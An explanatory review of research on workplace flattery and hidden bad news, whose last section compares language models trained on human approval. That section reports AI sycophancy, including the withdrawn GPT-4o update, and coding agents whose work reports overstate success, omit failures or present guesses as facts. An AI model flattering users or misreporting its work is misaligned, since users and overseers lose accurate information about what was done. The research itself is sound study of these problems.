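These results fit calculation better than the other explanations. Participants adjusted their behaviour within a single session, before anyone had rewarded them for it, and a fixed disposition would not change with the instructions. But students arrive with years of practice at pleasing teachers and may do so out of habit, without thinking. The experiments show that people match their behaviour to the situation, but people could do this without planning it.

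People seem to know which situations call for flattery. Hamilton had students read conversations containing flattery, agreement or boasting, after a message that made ingratiation seem likely or unlikely. The students found the same conversations more coherent when the message made ingratiation seem likely.

A better test of whether people flatter by calculation would vary the size of the reward, since someone weighing costs and benefits should flatter more for more money. Hamilton noted in 1983 that nobody had tried this, and that experimenters had typically offered one to three dollars or course credit. Workers in Robin and colleagues' study conformed less when it cost them more, and civil servants in de Janvry and colleagues' study courted evaluators less when they were unsure who the evaluators were. Both findings suggest that people calculate, or at least that they have a habit that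 responds quickly to incentives.

### What a flatterer could learn from his ratings

Reinforcement can teach people to flatter only if flattery consistently brings different results from ordinary behaviour. Bolino and colleagues measured that difference five times in their accounting experiment. The ingratiating confederate complimented supervisors on their clothes and teaching, while the neutral one said little beyond "hello" and "thank you". Both performed equally well. The table gives their average performance ratings on a seven-point scale.

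| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiating confederate | 4.93 | 4.96 | 5.12 | 5.10 | 5.06 |
| Neutral confederate | 4.75 | 4.83 | 4.61 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The ingratiator's ratings advantage over the neutral confederate grew by 0.43 points between the first and last rounds, as it would need to for someone to learn from the reward. But 0.30 points of that increase came from the neutral confederate's falling ratings, and only 0.13 from the ingratiator's rising ones. Supervisors may have come to like the neutral confederate less because he hardly spoke. And since the confederate followed a script, the experiment measured the reward for flattery, not whether anyone learns from it.

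A real employee sees only his own ratings. An employee who flattered in every round would have seen his scores barely move, so to discover that flattery helped he would sometimes have had to hold back and compare. The average difference was 0.34 points. Suppose his ratings also vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.8, about as much as ratings varied between supervisors in the experiment. A single rating after flattery would then be higher than a single rating without it only about 62 times in 100. With ten ratings of each kind, the average after flattery would be higher about 83 times in 100, but collecting those ratings would take twenty years at one appraisal a year.

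Annual ratings are therefore a poor way to learn flattery. If rewards do shape flattery, the effective ones are probably immediate, such as a smile or a longer conversation. Supervisors did like the ingratiating confederate more from the first round.

The supervisors also rewarded self-promotion. The confederate who promoted himself got higher average ratings than the ingratiator in four of the five rounds, and supervisors liked him slightly more in all five. With about 16 supervisors in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but a learner in this experiment would have had at least as much reason to boast as to flatter. Bolino and colleagues thought the short session resembled a job tryout, where boasting is more acceptable. In ordinary jobs, Higgins and colleagues found that self-promotion went with slightly lower ratings from supervisors. So the same person may learn different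 tactics from approval in different settings.

### New waiters over eight weeks

Bolino and colleagues also followed new waiting staff at two family restaurants in the American Midwest. The staff reported their impression management about two weeks after starting and again eight weeks later. Three supervisors rated how likeable the staff were and how well they worked. The researchers had complete answers for 28 employees the first time and 20 the second.

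At first, supervisors somewhat preferred staff who ingratiated more (r = 0.34). Eight weeks later, the correlation was close to zero (-0.05). Ingratiation was almost unrelated to performance ratings at either time (0.03 and -0.01). The reward for ingratiation did not grow as it had in the laboratory, but a sample of 20 employees can't establish much. The correlation of -0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.4.

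The staff did not appear to learn to ingratiate more. Their average ingratiation was 3.07 on a five-point scale both at the start and eight weeks later, although there may have been little reward to learn from. Those who ingratiated more at the start also tended to do so the second time (r = 0.56), which could reflect a stable disposition or habits formed in earlier jobs.

One set of correlations does look like reinforcement. Supervisors' early liking for an employee correlated at 0.50 with the employee's ingratiation eight weeks later, and at 0.31 with ingratiation measured at the same time as the liking. Early performance ratings hardly predicted later ingratiation (0.09). Perhaps supervisors' warmth encouraged some employees to continue. But early liking also predicted later self-promotion (0.54) and later apologies and excuses (0.40). Employees probably talk more to a supervisor who likes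 them, which gives them more chances to do all of these things.

Several of the new restaurant employees left before the second survey, so Bolino and colleagues could also have tested for selection. They compared the performance ratings of those who left and those who stayed and found no significant difference, but to test selection they would have had to compare how much the two groups had ingratiated.

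### People who already tend to please

Selection requires that some people ingratiate more than others whoever the boss is, and personality research suggests that they do. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Hamilton reports that Kauffman and Steiner found that people high in it were more aware of ingratiation as an option and used it more often when the superior controlled the reward. Self-monitoring means watching social cues and adjusting one's behaviour to suit them. Hamilton argued that high self-monitors are more likely to ingratiate because they are better at spotting opportunities to do it.

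Both traits make people respond to opportunities, so they do not separate disposition from calculation very cleanly. A Machiavellian is close to being someone who calculates more than others do. *Antecedents of impression management among managers in public leisure service organizations* (Valerius, 1990) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Park superintendents who scored high on what Valerius called goal relevance directed more impression management at their directors, which may reflect either a permanent trait or an accurate view of what their goals required.

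Insecurity may also lead people to ingratiate. Nagy, Kacmar and Harris, in *Dispositional and Situational Factors as Predictors of Impression Management Behaviors*, surveyed 144 state employees and found that those with lower core self-evaluations (a lower opinion of their own worth and ability) used more of all five of Jones and Pittman's strategies. These employees are almost the opposite of the confident schemer that Machiavellianism suggests. A bad year at work could both lower people's opinion of themselves and make them flatter more, so a single survey cannot show that the low self-evaluation came first.

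Stern and Westphal's survey covered 134 chief executives and 765 directors, according to strategy+business, and the subtlest flatterers in it often had a background in law, sales or politics. They may have learned to flatter there, since a salesman finds out within minutes whether his approach has worked, while an engineer may wait a year. Or sales may attract people who are already good at flattery and drive out those who are not.

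Even stable differences would not prove that evaluators promote people for flattery. *Revisiting the relationship between impression management and job* (2014) reports that in two samples of sales staff, people who scored higher on impression management brought in more revenue. This held after controlling for conscientiousness in one sample and cognitive ability in the other. In jobs that depend on winning people over, a company that promotes its best performers will therefore promote good impression managers too, even if no supervisor is swayed by charm.

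Selection also has less effect if people's behaviour changes after promotion. The top tenth of employees by supervisors' ratings are about 0.3 standard deviations above average in ingratiation. If their ingratiation were no steadier than that of Westphal and Stern's managers, for whom the correlation over two years was 0.42, the promoted group would be about 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.13, standard deviations above average two years later. Some of the instability is measurement error, so the true figure is probably higher, but a single round of promotion would not make a company's managers much more ingratiating.

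### What nobody has followed for long enough

The best evidence that people learn from experience concerns punishment, as with the "yes man" whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed. Westphal and Poonam Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors in Line*, reported that directors whose peers had shunned them for helping to limit a chief executive's power were less likely to support such limits again. This is evidence that people learn to stop challenging others, which is not quite the same as learning to praise them.

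Comparable evidence about rewards is missing. Wayne and Liden followed new employees for six months but measured impression management only once, so they could not see whether it changed. Westphal and Stern measured it twice, but toward different chief executives. Bolino and colleagues measured it twice toward the same supervisors, but over only eight weeks, and just 20 people remained at the end. To test for reinforcement, researchers would have to follow a large group of newcomers for several years, record what each one did and how the boss responded, and track those who left. A change of boss partway through would be especially useful for showing whether people adapted at once, slowly or not at all.

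### Talking oneself into it

Some people clearly know that they are flattering someone. Managers have admitted in questionnaires to agreeing with views they did not share, and some tactics need planning. The Kellogg School of Management (2010), for example, describes people who covertly find out a manager's opinions from his contacts and then express the same opinions to him. But questionnaires can measure only the ingratiation that people recognize in themselves and are willing to report.

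Jones thought that people often fail to recognize their own ingratiation. *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977) summarizes the three things Jones thought decide whether someone will ingratiate: how much they want the reward, how likely they think they are to succeed, and how legitimate the attempt feels. People do not like to think of themselves as flatterers, but Jones argued that they can often convince themselves that they are not flattering anyone. An engineer who would hate to mislead her director can praise him without guilt once she believes what she says.

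Westphal and Shani's study of corporate directors, *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, examines how people might come to believe their own flattery. As Fradera (2016) explains in *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target*, each of the 278 directors was due to meet another director who had a say in appointments to a board the first might join. The researchers surveyed them several times before the meeting, asking how much they thought about what they had in common with that colleague and how much about their differences. They also asked about behaviour at the meeting, including compliments, expressions of admiration, smiles and laughter.

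Directors tended to dwell on common ground and avoid thinking about differences, especially when the other person was unlike them. A black woman meeting a much older white man might think about the years both of them had spent in the same industry. Westphal and Shani argue that the admiration this produces is real, so the director's behaviour seems more sincere. The more a director thought this way, the more effective the ingratiation was at winning a recommendation. According to Fradera, those who did it most were nearly three times as likely to get one as those who did it an average amount.

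The comparison is between an extreme group and an average one, so the typical benefit is smaller. The researchers also did not tell anyone what to think about, so prior liking could explain the result. Directors who already liked a colleague would dwell on what they shared and would also get on better with him at the meeting. The habit helped most with dissimilar colleagues, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since directors would have had to look harder for common ground with them.

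Westphal told The University Record that the successful directors seem to be "strategic", but Fradera points out that nobody knows how aware they were of what they were doing. A director could easily want a board seat without wanting to mislead anyone. Every thought he has about the colleague may be true, but he has chosen which ones to think about, roughly as the engineer does with the facts in her report.

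An evaluator who could detect every insincere compliment could still be misled this way. Suppose 30 of the engineer's 100 colleagues admire the director's decision to start early, and another 30 talk themselves into admiring it in the week before he rates them. If all 60 praise the decision, a perfect lie detector would pass every compliment, and the director would count twice as many admirers as there were a month earlier. He could discover that half of them had only just changed their minds if he knew what they thought before their ratings were due.

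## Which ways of evaluating people reduce flattery and hidden bad news

A director cannot detect flattery that the flatterer believes, so his company would have to change how it evaluates people. Each explanation of ingratiation suggests a way to do that. If flattery works by making the evaluator like the flatterer, the company should keep liking from affecting scores. If flattery is a rational response to subjective evaluation, the company should reduce what an employee gains by pleasing one person. If fear keeps people quiet, the company should make speaking up safer.

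Researchers have tested some of these remedies much better than others. The table ranks them by strength of evidence, strongest first. There is no good evidence that any of them reduces both flattery and silence.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding which supervisor will rate | Courting the evaluator | Randomized trial in real workplaces |
| Handing work to a successor | Hidden bad news | Records of one bank with a rotation rule |
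| Structured interviews | Flattery and self-promotion, in hiring only | Pooled studies |
| Raters whom nobody has courted | Flattery and self-promotion | Comparison between interview studies |
| Supervisors who invite input | Hidden bad news | Surveys and a laboratory experiment |
| Written or anonymous messages | Hidden bad news | Laboratory experiments with students |
| Objective measures | Perhaps flattery, but they can add hidden bad news | One laboratory experiment for the benefit, real firms for the harm |
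| Job security and weaker incentives | Unclear | Indirect comparisons |
| Accountability and training for raters | Neither, so far | Little direct evidence |

### Hiding who the evaluator will be

If people agree with their boss because it benefits them, they should do it less when they don't know which boss's evaluation counts. De Janvry and colleagues tested this with 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 Chinese townships. All were graduates on two-year contracts, and most were eager for a permanent post, which depended on a satisfactory evaluation. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, who both assigned work. The researchers randomly chose one of the two to give the evaluation that counted. They told some civil servants which one at the start of the year and told the others only at the end. They did not tell the supervisors.

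When civil servants knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them significantly higher than the other did. When they did not know, the gap disappeared, and they did better on a series of performance indicators.

Suppose an hour on the director's pet project raises his rating of the engineer by 3 points and doesn't change her other supervisor's rating, while an hour on ordinary work raises both ratings by 2. If she knows the director will rate her, she gains more from the pet project. If the two supervisors are equally likely to rate her, the pet project raises her rating by 1.5 points on average, and ordinary work still raises it by 2. But if an hour on the pet project raised the director's rating by 5 points, the average would be 2.5, and she would choose the project in either case.

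A worker who does not know which of two supervisors will judge her could flatter both, since compliments take little effort. De Janvry and colleagues checked for this and found that extra courting of supervisors and colleagues could not explain the better work. But they could not observe flattery or personal favours directly, and they treat their evidence on these as only suggestive. The experiment shows most clearly that people divide their effort differently when they do not know who will judge it. It did not test whether they passed on more bad news.

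The remedy also requires two supervisors who know the work. Chinese local government is designed to have them, but the engineer's director may be the only senior person who understands her trials.

### Handing work to someone who can check it

Economists who study careers expect people to hide news that reflects badly on their ability, and have long suggested moving people between tasks because a newcomer has no reason to protect a predecessor's record. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) tested this at a multinational bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*. Each loan officer managed lending to a set of companies and rated each company's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years, so officers knew roughly when a successor might take over.

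During the first two years of a relationship, loan officers' ratings grew more optimistic than those of other banks lending to the same company, and they became worse at predicting default. Both trends reversed in the third year. After allowing for other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 at the end of the second year defaulted as often as those rated 1, but among companies rated at the end of the third year, the gap was 28 percentage points. Ratings that a computer calculated from the companies' accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern, so the change was probably in the officers' candour and not in the companies. The officers' ratings also became more accurate when the bank did not end up replacing them, so the prospect of being replaced was enough to improve the ratings.

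The bank's records suggest why officers behaved this way. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer companies. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. If the news would come out only through a successor, reporting it herself is better for her career once the chance of exposure exceeds one in two, assuming exposure does twice the damage, or one in four, assuming it does four times the damage. In the second year a handover is unlikely, so keeping quiet is better for her career.

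This is the strongest evidence that changing how a firm evaluates people brings out bad news, because the researchers could compare what officers reported with what later happened to the borrowers. It comes from one bank, though, and concerns officers hiding their own failures. The engineer would take a risk by calling the third trial "a point to watch" if another engineer were about to repeat it. But her successor would also want the approval of the director, who decided on the early start, so rotating engineers does little to expose a mistake made by the person who rates them all.

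Rotation can also hurt performance, as Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found using loan records in *Costs of Job Rotation*. They point out that rotation disciplines people only if management can tell whose fault a problem is. When others can't verify the information, the old officer and the new one can each blame the other, and both may work less hard.

### Structured interviews

The liking view implies that evaluators should have less room to act on a general impression. In a structured interview, the employer standardizes the questions and often has interviewers score the answers against examples of good and bad ones. In a meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, cited in a review by Levashina and colleagues (2014), the correlation between candidates' verbal tactics and their ratings was 0.27 in interviews with little structure and 0.17 in those with a lot. For nonverbal tactics such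 as smiling and eye contact, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.30.

Levashina and colleagues pooled studies of structured interviews only. Self-promotion correlated at 0.26 with ratings, and tactics focused on the interviewer, such as flattery and agreement, correlated at 0.13. Peck and Levashina also found 0.13 for interviewer-focused tactics across interviews of all kinds, so this doesn't show that structure weakens the effect of flattery in particular. Barrick and colleagues' data provide better evidence because they allow a comparison within one dataset. In highly structured interviews, the correlation with ratings was 37 percent lower for verbal tactics and 25 percent lower for nonverbal ones.

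The higher figure for self-promotion is not necessarily a failure, because structured interviews often ask candidates to describe what they have done, and a candidate who describes real accomplishments attractively gives the interviewer useful information. Levashina and colleagues note that many studies use a questionnaire that mixes honest self-promotion with exaggeration, so nobody can say how much of the 0.26 is error.

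Almost all candidates still use some impression management tactic in structured interviews, but the type of question may affect which one. In four studies with 467 participants, candidates promoted themselves more when asked about past behaviour (2.93 on average) than when asked what they would do in an imagined situation (1.99). They used interviewer-focused tactics, such as flattery, less when asked about the past (1.80 against 2.18), though that difference could be chance. Asking about the past might therefore reduce flattery but increase boasting. Boasting is at least easier to check, which is probably why fewer candidates use these tactics in interviews for internal promotion.

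Levashina and colleagues also suspect that interviewers should score each answer right after hearing it instead of giving one score at the end. Their evidence is about differences between groups such as men and women, not flattery. Scoring this way would still suit an annual appraisal, because a director who scored each trial as it finished would have less time to forget why he had discounted a compliment.

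Interviewers who follow a fixed structure may ignore charm even when the job requires it. A waiter has to seem likeable within a minute or two, so a candidate who manages this in an interview has shown a relevant skill. Overall, employers still seem to gain more than they lose from structured interviews. According to Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012), three major meta-analyses all found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, although performance is often measured by a supervisor's rating, which flattery can also raise. Structured interviews also do nothing to stop the people they select from later withholding information from their bosses.

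### Raters whom nobody has courted

If flattery works because the target enjoys it, an employer could reduce its effect by having someone else do the rating. The gap Peck and Levashina found between targets' and observers' reactions to flattery also appears when all impression-management tactics are combined. Together, the tactics correlated at 0.20 with targets' ratings and 0.08 with observers'. The observers' figure comes from eight samples that vary a great deal, and the studies of targets and observers may differ in other ways.

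At work, the usual version is to add raters. Suppose flattery earns the engineer 0.4 extra points from the director. If he and three other people rate her and she has flattered only him, her average rises by 0.1. The average is also more reliable. If any two supervisors' scores correlate at 0.52, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.81, by the standard formula for pooling raters:

4 × 0.52 / (1 + 3 × 0.52) = 0.81.

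Both gains depend on the raters judging separately. If the director gives his opinion first and the other three want to stay on good terms with him, the company in effect gets only his rating. If the engineer flatters all four, she regains the full 0.4. The other three may also know less about her work, so the company may replace a biased opinion with vaguer ones.

De Janvry and colleagues cite Wu's (2017) study of a newspaper, in which reporters did better work when both mid-level and top editors made editorial decisions.

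### Supervisors who invite input

Researchers who think fear and mistrust cause employees' silence recommend that supervisors change. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern, feeling powerless had a significantly smaller effect on silence when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. Scrimpshire and colleagues' survey of healthcare staff had similar results.

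Surveys cannot show whether openness makes people talk, or whether people who get on well with a supervisor both tell him more and think him more open. The employee's perception of openness also mattered in these studies. A director who announces that his door is always open may change nothing if his staff remember what happened to the last person who criticized him. The burden falls mainly on him, since he has to hear criticism without punishing it, which is hard for managers who feel threatened by it.

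An open workplace may do nothing to discourage impression management. Zivnuska, Kacmar and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive Effects of Impression Management and Organizational Politics on Job Performance*, surveyed 112 office workers at an American financial company and had their 14 supervisors rate them. The workers reported whether the company encouraged people to speak frankly or rewarded them for going along, and how much they tried to look like model employees, for instance by working harder when the supervisor would see the results.

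Among workers who thought the company valued frankness, those who promoted themselves a lot got ratings about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than those who did so little. Among workers who thought people got ahead by going along, self-promotion made no difference. The researchers suggest that supervisors see through workers who are cynical about the company and trust the ones who aren't. The result concerns self-promotion, not flattery, and all 112 workers were at the same company, so it compares people's opinions of one workplace, not open workplaces with closed ones.

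### Written and anonymous messages

If people soften bad news because they dread the recipient's reaction, they should soften it less when they can't see the recipient. Sussman and Sproull (1999), in *Straight Talk*, asked 117 students to give someone feedback by computer, by telephone or face to face. The feedback concerned a résumé that participants believed a fellow student had sent to the campus careers centre (INFORMS, *DELIVERING BAD NEWS BY E-MAIL IS MORE ACCURATE, LESS PAINFUL, STUDY SUGGESTS*, 1999). Participants distorted negative comments less by computer than by telephone or in person, and they felt more comfortable giving them. The telephone was no better than meeting in person, so being out of sight is apparently not enough. The medium made no difference to positive comments.

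The participants in Sussman and Sproull's study were giving criticism to a peer who had asked for it and could not harm them. Sussman and Sproull suggested that e-mail might be especially useful for telling superiors bad news, but they did not test that. In Dibble's later study, students who imagined telling a friend about a failed exam were just as reluctant to do it by text or e-mail as in person. Both results can hold, because a person may put off writing a message and still write it more plainly than she would have said it. But a plain message helps only if it is sent, and Rodney Rocha never sent the e-mail containing his strongest objection about the shuttle Columbia.

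Sussman and Sproull also warned that people might discount bad news sent electronically, or take offence at it, because they expected to hear serious news in person. This is probably less of a problem now that e-mail is so common.

Anonymous reporting should in principle reduce both flattery and hidden bad news, since an anonymous compliment earns the flatterer nothing and the boss can't punish an anonymous warning. The closest evidence on silence is mixed. When Bond and Anderson's participants thought the recipient could not see them, they delivered bad test results as quickly as good ones. But people who found the lost postcards held back bad news even though nobody could have traced it to them. Anonymity removes the fear of blame, but people may still stay silent out of kindness or because they think speaking up is pointless.

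Anonymity also has practical limits. If only three people saw the engineer's third trial, the director can guess who wrote to him, and if he can't, he has nobody to question about what went wrong.

### Objective measures and later results

There is little evidence that measuring performance objectively reduces flattery. Prendergast's argument applies only where bosses rely on opinion, which suggests that other measures might help. Zivnuska and colleagues expected employees not to bother with impression management when the supervisor has an objective measure of their work, but did not test this. In Robin and colleagues' laboratory experiment, managers with a better measure of performance gave it more weight but still paid workers for agreeing with them.

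There is more evidence that people manipulate the measures. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loan officers who were paid by the volume they lent and whose system approved loans on verifiable data alone. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers entered it again with changed figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. If a weak application has a one in five chance of passing on each try, it has about a two in three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing within five tries.

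Hertzberg and colleagues list similar cases. Pension fund managers sell losing shares before their annual evaluation, police record crimes as less serious than they are, and teachers cheat on their pupils' standardized tests. These people are no longer trying to please a boss, but they are still hiding bad news. A company that replaces opinions with numbers when it evaluates people may therefore get less flattery but have more bad news withheld from superiors.

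Waiting to judge people by results prevents some flattery and hidden bad news, since a borrower's default is hard to fake. But officers at the Argentine bank gave optimistic ratings for two years, even though the bank would eventually learn which companies defaulted. They became more candid when someone else was about to review the same company.

### Job security and weaker incentives

The theory of weak incentives implies that people report more honestly when they have less to gain from approval. In organizations, the evidence is indirect. Rasul and Rogger, cited by De Janvry and colleagues, found that Nigerian public bodies with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer projects, especially where the civil servants were more experienced. Experienced staff may have learned how to influence the people who monitored them, but governments may also monitor most closely where projects are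 already going wrong.

Job security may not stop people from hiding bad news. All but one of the Argentine loan officers kept their jobs throughout the seven-year study, but they hid bad news anyway. They apparently cared about how many companies the bank would trust them with, which a secure job does not guarantee.

The prospect of rotation did not affect the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers. Hertzberg and colleagues see this as a sign that people with established reputations worry less about their careers. If so, the older officers may have been candid all along, or they may have hidden bad news in both the first and third years without worrying about their careers.

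### Holding raters to account and training them

Another approach is to keep the same system and try to improve the evaluator. Peck and Levashina cite research in which people judged more accurately and consistently when they had to justify their judgements. Yet in their own data, interviewers filling real jobs resisted flattery no better than people in mock interviews. Accountability may also backfire, because a manager who has to justify his ratings to his own boss has an evaluator to please too, and the easiest ratings to defend are those his boss already agrees with.

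Training assumes that raters can learn to spot the tactics. Levashina and colleagues say that interviewer training still needs study, as does whether interviewers can recognize honest and deceptive impression management at all. In *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*, Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) compared the tactics that applicants for real jobs reported using with those their interviewers noticed. They concluded that interviewers may find the tactics hard to identify, partly because they overestimate their ability to see through applicants. A course on the warning signs of flattery could easily make interviewers more overconfident.

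## Whether AI systems trained on human approval behave the same way

Researchers can show a language model the same trial results a thousand times, changing almost nothing except what the director seems to believe, which would be impossible with the engineer. They can therefore test the comparison with employees one behaviour at a time.

### Agreeing with the user

The earliest tests looked for opinion conformity. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues put a short biography before each question, such as that of a PhD candidate at MIT, and checked whether the model's answer moved toward the views such a person might hold. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models whether they were sure and counted how often the models gave up a correct answer. Batzner and colleagues criticize both methods because an answer that suits a PhD candidate may be sensible personalization, and a model that wavers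 under questioning may be unreliable in general.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs for a developer. The user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted, and the researchers checked whether the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. They collected six replies from each of 14 combinations of model and surrounding software. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along silently. Codex did so every time, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash in a tool called OpenCode. In Google's own tool, the same Gemini model did so three times out of six.

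Six replies give only a rough estimate of how often an agent conforms. An agent that never conformed in six replies could still conform in up to about 39 percent of cases. But if every agent conformed half the time, each would have only a 1 in 64 chance of never conforming in six replies, so it is very unlikely to be luck that four agents never conformed and two always did.

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was honest about false premises in 80 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, it scored 95.4 percent, the same as the best earlier models. Models therefore still conform to users, but the degree varies so much that it must also depend on what developers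 reward besides approval.

### An update that users liked

An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows how the balance between rewards can shift. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

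The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores an answer that agrees with a mistaken user 0.5 points lower than one that corrects him, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (0.8 × −0.5 + 0.2 × 1). If that weight falls to 60 percent and each signal's scores stay the same, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher.

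OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

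Like the voters in Chatbot Arena, the users were judging replies to their own messages, which may be why they missed what some testers partly noticed. But the testers were professionals who knew how the model was supposed to behave, which could also explain the difference.

The incident is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report how much more often the model agreed with users. It does show that users' approval of an answer can be a poor guide to whether the model's developer, or even the users themselves a week later, will be happy with it.

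### Praise, and whether it comes with agreement

Flattery is harder to measure than agreement because some praise is deserved. *Sycophantic Praise* compares the praise in a reply with the amount the user deserves, which depends on how good the contribution is and what is expected of that user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it. The table shows how often three models gave excessive praise.

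| Model | All topics | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in only 1.3 percent of replies to economics questions and 0.3 percent of replies to chemistry questions. If Jones was right that ingratiators avoid statements that someone could prove false, people should also flatter more on subjects like morality, where nobody can show that an argument is less thoughtful than a compliment implies.

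The figures depend on which praise is judged excessive rather than deserved. Two teachers with over 30 years' experience, given only a definition of praise, agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45).

Praise and agreement seem to go together in people, but they look like separate things inside a language model. Westphal and Stern combined compliments, agreement and favours into one ingratiation score, which makes sense if managers who do one tend to do the others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examined the lists of numbers that a model computes at each stage, or layer, of processing a text. The researchers averaged these numbers over replies that contained flattery and subtracted the average over replies that did not. This gave them a direction for flattery in the model's internal activity, and they found directions for wrongly agreeing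 and rightly agreeing in the same way.

The researchers then added a multiple of one direction to the model's activations as it answered. Adding the flattery direction made the model flatter more and hardly changed how often it agreed. Adding the direction for wrong agreement made it agree with false claims more often and had little effect on how much it praised.

The two findings are compatible because behaviours that occur together, as in the survey, can still be changed separately, as in the experiment on models. If raters like both praise and agreement, training will tend to increase both even though nothing inside the model connects them.

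*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a closer comparison because its participants judged chatbots. Across three samples with 877 participants, the answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which covers flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so people saw agreement and flattery as related but distinct. They thought better of excited chatbots and worse of obsequious ones, which gives developers who rely on approval a reason to remove the crude flattery and keep the enthusiasm.

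The experiment inside models also bears on whether they deceive. In the early layers of one model, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07, so the model was processing the two cases differently, although its reply, "yes, the answer is 5", would look the same. That resembles a subordinate who knows the boss is wrong more than one whom the boss has persuaded. But *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* leaves open how this relates to deception, and most of its tests used simple sums and facts.

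### Reporting that the work is done

A language model would be filtering upward if it overstated its success or left out errors when reporting to the user. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues raised this worry in 2024, when they found that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing raters that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate. The question has since become a practical one, because developers often read a coding agent's report instead of checking its work.

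Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real conversations with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error. It discovered that its new code was throwing away every instruction it was supposed to run only after the user restarted the server and saw the same error.

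If each report in a chain of three agents had a 37 percent chance of containing such a claim, only about a quarter of chains would contain none. That share would be somewhat higher if the agents tended to fail on the same tasks.

*Low-Cost Assays* seems to contradict this. It found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done: most of its 14 combinations never did so in 12 runs, and the worst did so twice. But it counted only this kind of misreport, on small tasks where the researchers had planted a shortcut. Yang, He and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including a faulty explanation of a bug that the agent had fixed.

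Neither study reports how often an agent hides a failure it has noticed, as the engineer does when she calls her third trial "a point to watch". Several findings suggest that agents often don't notice. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave agents tasks in business software and found that they almost always reported success and seemed unaware of their mistakes. The software rejected badly formed commands but accepted ones that broke company policy, so the agents got no sign that they had broken it.

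*Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 of its runs on a set of programming problems, but only 44 percent of the fixes passed the project's tests. When a model repeatedly failed the same problem, its wrong fixes were nearly identical. This suggests that it had misunderstood the problem, since an agent trying to hide a known failure would have no reason to be so consistent.

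Anthropic has a test that comes closer to the engineer's case. It gives a model the record of a coding job with failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests, and checks how honestly the model summarizes it. Digital Applied (2026), describing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a dishonest summary rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older model's rate is the best sign that a model may leave out bad news that is in the record, though it could also have overlooked some of the failures.

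Good results on such a test do not guarantee candour in ordinary work. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same card describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An employee who is too hurried or careless to check will also send superiors overly optimistic reports, even when not motivated by fear or ambition.

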